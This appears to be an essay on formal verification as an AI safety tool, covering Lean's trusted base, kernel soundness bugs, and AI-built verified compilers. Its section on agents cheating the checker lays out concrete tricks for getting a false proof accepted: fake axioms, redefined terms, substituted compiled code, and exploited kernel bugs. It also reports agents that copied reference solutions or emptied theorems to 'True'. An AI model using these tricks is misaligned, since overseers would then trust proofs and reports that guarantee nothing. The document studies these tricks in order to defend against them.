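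No single profession can write the formula for harm to people. Pharmacologists can set a maximum concentration for a drug, which leaves out patients who react badly to a normal dose. Ammann suggests limiting how much an AI system may add to the risk of doing nothing:

```
Pr[harm if it acts] − Pr[harm if it does nothing] ≤ ε
```

Somebody still has to define harm and choose ε, and the people who bear the risk may disagree with the people who profit from it. ARIA treats this as a research problem. An earlier version of its *Safeguarded AI* page lists six teams studying how specifications can reflect social values, and Ammann's thesis calls for ways for affected groups to deliberate and bargain over acceptable risks.

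Indirect harm is even harder to rule out. An agent might send an ordinary series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in a hospital's database. To rule this out, the world model would have to include the hospital's software, with the bug, and every other system the agent could reach. A designer can avoid the problem by letting the agent contact only a few known systems, but this replaces the question of harm with an access rule again and makes the agent less useful.

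Nobody can yet write the formula for an agent's intentions or its honesty, because researchers don't know which numbers inside a network to look for. Suppose they found a pattern that appeared whenever a model lied in their experiments. A solver might then prove that the pattern never appears during a certain task. Researchers would still need experiments to test whether the model could lie without producing the pattern, and training a model to avoid the pattern might teach it to lie that way.

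Designers can instead limit what an agent can do, whatever its goal. `pay` protects the minimum balance even from an agent working for a thief, but the thief can still take everything above it.

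## What has to be trusted, and what proofs cost

The proof inside `pay` protects a real account only if the proof is valid and the computer runs the function that Lean checked. Both conditions depend on other software and on hardware. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold. For an agent whose safety-critical code is in Lean, it has these layers:

| Layer | Its job | State of verification |
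|---|---|---|
| Logic | Supplies the rules of inference and three standard axioms | Lean cannot prove its own consistency |
| Kernel | Checks every proof | Partly verified, in a second kernel written in Lean |
| Compiler | Turns Lean into C, and C into machine code | Verified compilers exist for C, but Lean's own is unverified |
| Run-time system | Manages memory and basic operations | Unverified |
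| GPU routines | Run the neural network fast | Unverified in TorchLean |
| Operating system and chip | Run everything else | Verified for a few small systems |

One of Lean's three axioms makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty type. The third makes related values equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. Mathematicians use all three routinely, so few people worry about them, but Lean's kernel, compiler and run-time system have all had bugs.

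### When the running program differs from the proved one

The security company Trail of Bits found a function in Lean that cuts a piece out of a text and has two meanings. If someone asks for one byte at an astronomically distant position, Lean's logic and the compiled program disagree:

```
logic:             extract text far (far + 1) = ""
compiled program:  extract text far (far + 1) = text
```

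Lean's `native_decide` command settles a question by compiling and running a program, then accepting the answer as proved. A bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 let this command prove two statements that together imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Anything can be proved from such a contradiction, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Anthropic's genuine formal proof takes 13 million lines.

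`native_decide` adds an extra axiom to the short proof, which Lean shows when asked to list the axioms used. But avoiding `native_decide` doesn't protect an agent, because the agent is also a compiled program. Suppose a gate is proved to send only the requested slice of a document, and the request is for a slice far beyond the document's end. The proof is valid and the slice should be empty, but the compiled program would have sent the whole document.

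The run-time system can fail in a similar way. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes feeding random inputs to a verified version of zlib and finding a buffer overflow, an access beyond the end of a block of memory. The overflow was in Lean's run-time system, which theorems about the compression code do not cover.

Proofs about programs also assume that memory keeps whatever the program last wrote there. The Rowhammer attack breaks this assumption by reading one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in a neighbouring row. In 2019, Andreas Lööw and colleagues verified a simple processor, Silver, together with programs compiled for it, but their proof covers only the circuit's design, not the physical chip.

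### A proof about the proof checker

Every other proof depends on the kernel, so researchers have tried to verify kernels too. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues did this in HOL4 for the kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant for higher-order logic.

They first gave the logic a meaning in set theory, where each type stands for a non-empty set and each term for a member of one. They then proved that every rule of inference derives only true statements from true statements. (Fallenstein and Kumar's method for trusting successors relies on a soundness theorem of this kind.) Next, they wrote the kernel's functions inside HOL4, following the original code closely, and proved that each function produces only theorems that the rules allow. Finally, a tool translated the functions into CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and produced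 a proof for each translation.

The simplest rule shows what such a proof covers. Given a proposition p, the function `ASSUME` returns the theorem "p, assuming p". It must first check that p is a proposition, because "7, assuming 7" means nothing. Kumar and colleagues proved that `ASSUME` either returns a theorem that the rules allow or reports an error.

The remaining assumption is that there is a universe of sets containing an infinite set. Gödel's second theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable. Kumar and colleagues could prove consistency only for the logic without its axiom of infinity. HOL4 is also unverified, although other checkers can recheck its exported proofs. Even a prover that checked its own correctness proof might have a bug that makes it accept an invalid one.

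Their proof covers the kernel as a CakeML program but not its machine code, which they left to later work. Magnus Myreen and Jared Davis had already proved that the machine code of Milawa, the prover that lets users replace its checker, prints only true theorems. Milawa's logic is weaker than HOL, so their proof did not need the assumption about an infinite set.

Lean's logic is richer and its kernel is harder to verify. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a kernel written in Lean, with proofs that parts of it are correct. The work also exposed a soundness bug, a fault that lets a checker accept a false theorem. The proofs still don't cover inductive types, Lean's general mechanism for defining data, and in July 2026 an error in that area produced a false theorem.

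### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar, first author on the HOL work, published a "disproof" produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

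The two kernels had unrelated bugs, as the Lean team's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains. When one data type used another in its definition, Lean's kernel built an auxiliary type to handle the combination. The auxiliary type omitted an argument that no data depended on, so the kernel never checked that argument. nanoda checked it, but when an expression took a field out of a structure, nanoda didn't check which structure the expression named. The false proof put such an expression in the argument that Lean's kernel skipped.

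The Lean team published a fix an hour after receiving a minimal example, and nanoda's bug had been fixed the week before. Lean4Lean had the same bug as Lean's main kernel because its code for inductive types was ported from that kernel. Several kernels that share a design therefore give less protection than the same number of independently designed ones. Lean's Kernel Arena now runs every available checker on a collection of valid and invalid proofs and ranks the checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept.

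Other bugs turned up in the same weeks. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026). The notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026) list fixes for five soundness bugs and a possible sixth. People have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, as Paulson points out in *Why is it all in the kernel?*

The Collatz bug did not threaten honest users, because triggering it required a program to send a malformed definition directly to the kernel. Lean reports an error if someone writes the same definition as ordinary source code. Such bugs matter when the author of a proof, which may now be an AI system, is trying to get a false theorem accepted.

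### From person-years to weeks

Proofs about real software used to take years. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, had taken around 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof. In 2013, Thomas Sewell and colleagues extended the guarantee to the compiled machine code, so the C compiler no longer had to be trusted.

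The first verified version of the C compiler CompCert took 42,000 lines of Rocq and three person-years of work spread over five years. The proof shows that the machine instructions the compiler produces behave as the C program allows. The core of the current version has 149,038 lines.

*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert and a large number of AI agents rewrote that core in Lean in about six weeks. The result has 391,963 lines and completes all 4,908 proofs on the project's list, with no axioms beyond the standard three. The expert sent 1,071 messages, nearly nine in ten of them about organising the work. Only three contained a technical suggestion, and an agent corrected one of those. The agents processed at least 83.5 billion tokens (pieces of words), mostly from text they had already read.

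The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements and left most proofs for later. All of this compiled. Then other agents compared the translation with the original and found 1,091 theorems that looked like this:

```lean
theorem compiler_correct : True := trivial
```

The statement had become `True`, which anyone can prove and guarantees nothing about a compiler. Wang and colleagues warn that a successful build doesn't rule out such errors. They held eleven broad rounds of review before most of the proof work began, and review and repair used 59% of the tokens. Mistakes that made a statement too strong were easier to find. In one case, agents trying to prove a theorem about floating-point numbers found a counterexample because the translation had dropped two assumptions.

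Nobody has proved that the Lean version matches the Rocq one. Wang and colleagues instead ran 18,807 programs through both compilers and got identical intermediate code after each of nine stages. In the last review of the proof list, 25 of the project's 166 parts still had no accepted result, and the expert decided to go ahead. The compiler's trusted base also includes Lean's unverified compiler and run-time system, the C parser, and the linker.

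A port is easier than a new proof, since the agents could follow an existing human argument. In a separate experiment, though, GPT-6 Astra also extended the proof. Given 24 hours to make compiled programs faster without losing the correctness theorem, it added three new optimisations with proofs, and test programs ran in 11.7% less time than with the original CompCert. The same model cut running time by only 2.3% on the Rocq version, but with one attempt on each, we can't tell whether Lean was the reason.

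Agents have also written large verified programs from scratch. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, from the team behind F*, another language with dependent types, reports two that each exceed 100,000 lines of code and proof. One is a garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory in programs written in OCaml. The other implements TLS 1.3, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and can exchange data with the widely used library OpenSSL. The team warns that agents can produce far more than people can review, and that somebody still has to check that "what is proven matches what is intended".

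Success rates on benchmarks are now so high that the tests are becoming less useful. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, GPT-5.4 wrote verified Lean code for 95.0% of 423 specifications, using at most 50 model calls for each. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) asked coding agents to fill in 100 missing proofs from 11 existing software projects. Without special tools, Claude Code and Codex filled in 93 to 100 of them, depending on the model and settings, at a cost of $0.70 to $1.64 per proof completed.

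### Agents that cheat the checker

An agent under pressure to deliver a proof has easier options than finding one. It could declare whatever it needs as an axiom:

```lean
axiom shortcut (P : Prop) : P

theorem floor_holds : ∀ request, 20 ≤ balanceAfter request :=
  shortcut _
```

The kernel accepts this, but the command `#print axioms floor_holds` exposes it by listing every axiom the theorem depends on. When Lwin ran this audit on the completed proofs, 82 to 89 of the 100 tasks passed. The other proofs relied on existing lemmas that were unfinished or that trusted compiled code. Lwin found no case in which an agent had added its own axiom.

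Changing what a theorem means is harder to notice. The greatest element of a set belongs to the set and is at least as large as every other member. If an agent redefines `IsGreatest` to require only membership, a theorem that 3 is the greatest element of {3, 8} becomes provable. The theorem's text is unchanged, so comparing the text alone would miss this.

Lean's *Comparator* guards against both tricks. The user writes a file, Challenge, with the theorem's statement and a placeholder for the proof. The agent writes a second file, Solution, with the same statement and a proof. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox, which limits what the file's code can reach, and exports the results as plain data. It then checks that every definition behind the statement is the same in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts it. The user can have nanoda check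 the proof too.

A reader then has to inspect only the short Challenge file and, if they agree with it, can skip the proof. For example, Levent Alpöge's 2026 disproof of one form of Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, available on Reservoir, has a Challenge file that defines how to count pairs of points at distance 1 and states the theorem.

Comparator needs the sandbox because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while it compiles. A malicious file could change the meaning of the word `theorem` or rewrite the Challenge file on disk. Comparator's guarantee assumes that the user has never compiled the agent's file outside the sandbox, that the sandbox works, and that at least one of the kernels is right. The Collatz proof broke the last assumption. Of the five soundness bugs fixed in Lean 4.33.0, two could get past Comparator if the user relied on Lean's kernel alone.

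If the agent has to supply a program or definition as well as a proof, Comparator checks that the program or definition has the required type, which may not be enough. Suppose someone asks whether a conjecture is true and leaves a blank of type `Prop` for the answer. The agent can fill the blank with the conjecture and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. A blank of type `{ a : Action // Safe s a }` is harder to exploit, although the agent can still take advantage of a weak definition of `Safe`.

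None of these checks on theorems controls which code the computer runs. Lean lets programmers replace a function when they compile it:

```lean
@[implemented_by payEverything]
def pay ...
```

The kernel checks `pay`, but the compiled agent runs `payEverything`. The feature that allows this exists so that programmers can substitute faster code. Lwin's system rejects any submission that uses it. CompCert4Lean uses `@[csimp]`, a safer alternative that requires a proof that the two functions are equal.

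Lwin's system also gives each finished proof to a fresh AI reviewer that cannot see how the first agent worked. The system ties the approval to a fingerprint of the file, because in 5 of 97 earlier cases the stored proof differed from the one submitted. The reviewer comes from the same model family as the author and may miss the same problems. In earlier runs, some agents found the benchmark's reference solutions on disk or online. A copied proof is still valid, so copying would matter little to someone who only wants safe software, but it makes the success rates misleading.

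*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a $256 bet between two specialists on whether such defences will hold. Max expects that within a year an AI-written proof of a significant result will pass Comparator and mislead experienced Lean users for at least 48 hours before anyone finds the flaw. He argues that companies train models by rewarding accepted proofs, and that such training has consistently taught models to cheat. Thomas, who works on Lean's tools, also expects cheating and more bugs, but he thinks experts would expose a false proof quickly because they can examine the exported data in many ways that the cheat was not designed to withstand.

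### What cheap proofs change

Cheap proofs help most with the ordinary code around a model, such as a payment gate, a permission check or the loop that carries out an agent's requests. This code has a clear structure, and its owner can often state what it must never do. People left it unproved mainly because proofs were expensive, but a proof now costs about a dollar for tasks like those in Lwin's benchmark. Proofs can also shrink the trusted base. For example, the F* team's verified garbage collector can replace the one in OCaml's run-time system. Someone could also write verified replacements for the parts of Lean's run-time system that have caused trouble.

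The remaining work is mostly reading specifications and deciding what they should say. If half of a benchmark's specifications can be wrong, as in CLEVER, a faster prover will produce valid proofs of wrong statements faster. AI reviewers can catch some of these errors, as they did with the 1,091 empty theorems, but they had the Rocq original to compare with. If an agent's owner has never written down which emails the agent may send, reviewers have no such reference for checking its specification.

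Better provers may not help as much with trained weights, because they can find a short proof that people have missed only if one exists. For now, easier proof-writing lets developers verify the gate in front of a language model, but not the model's choice of what to request.
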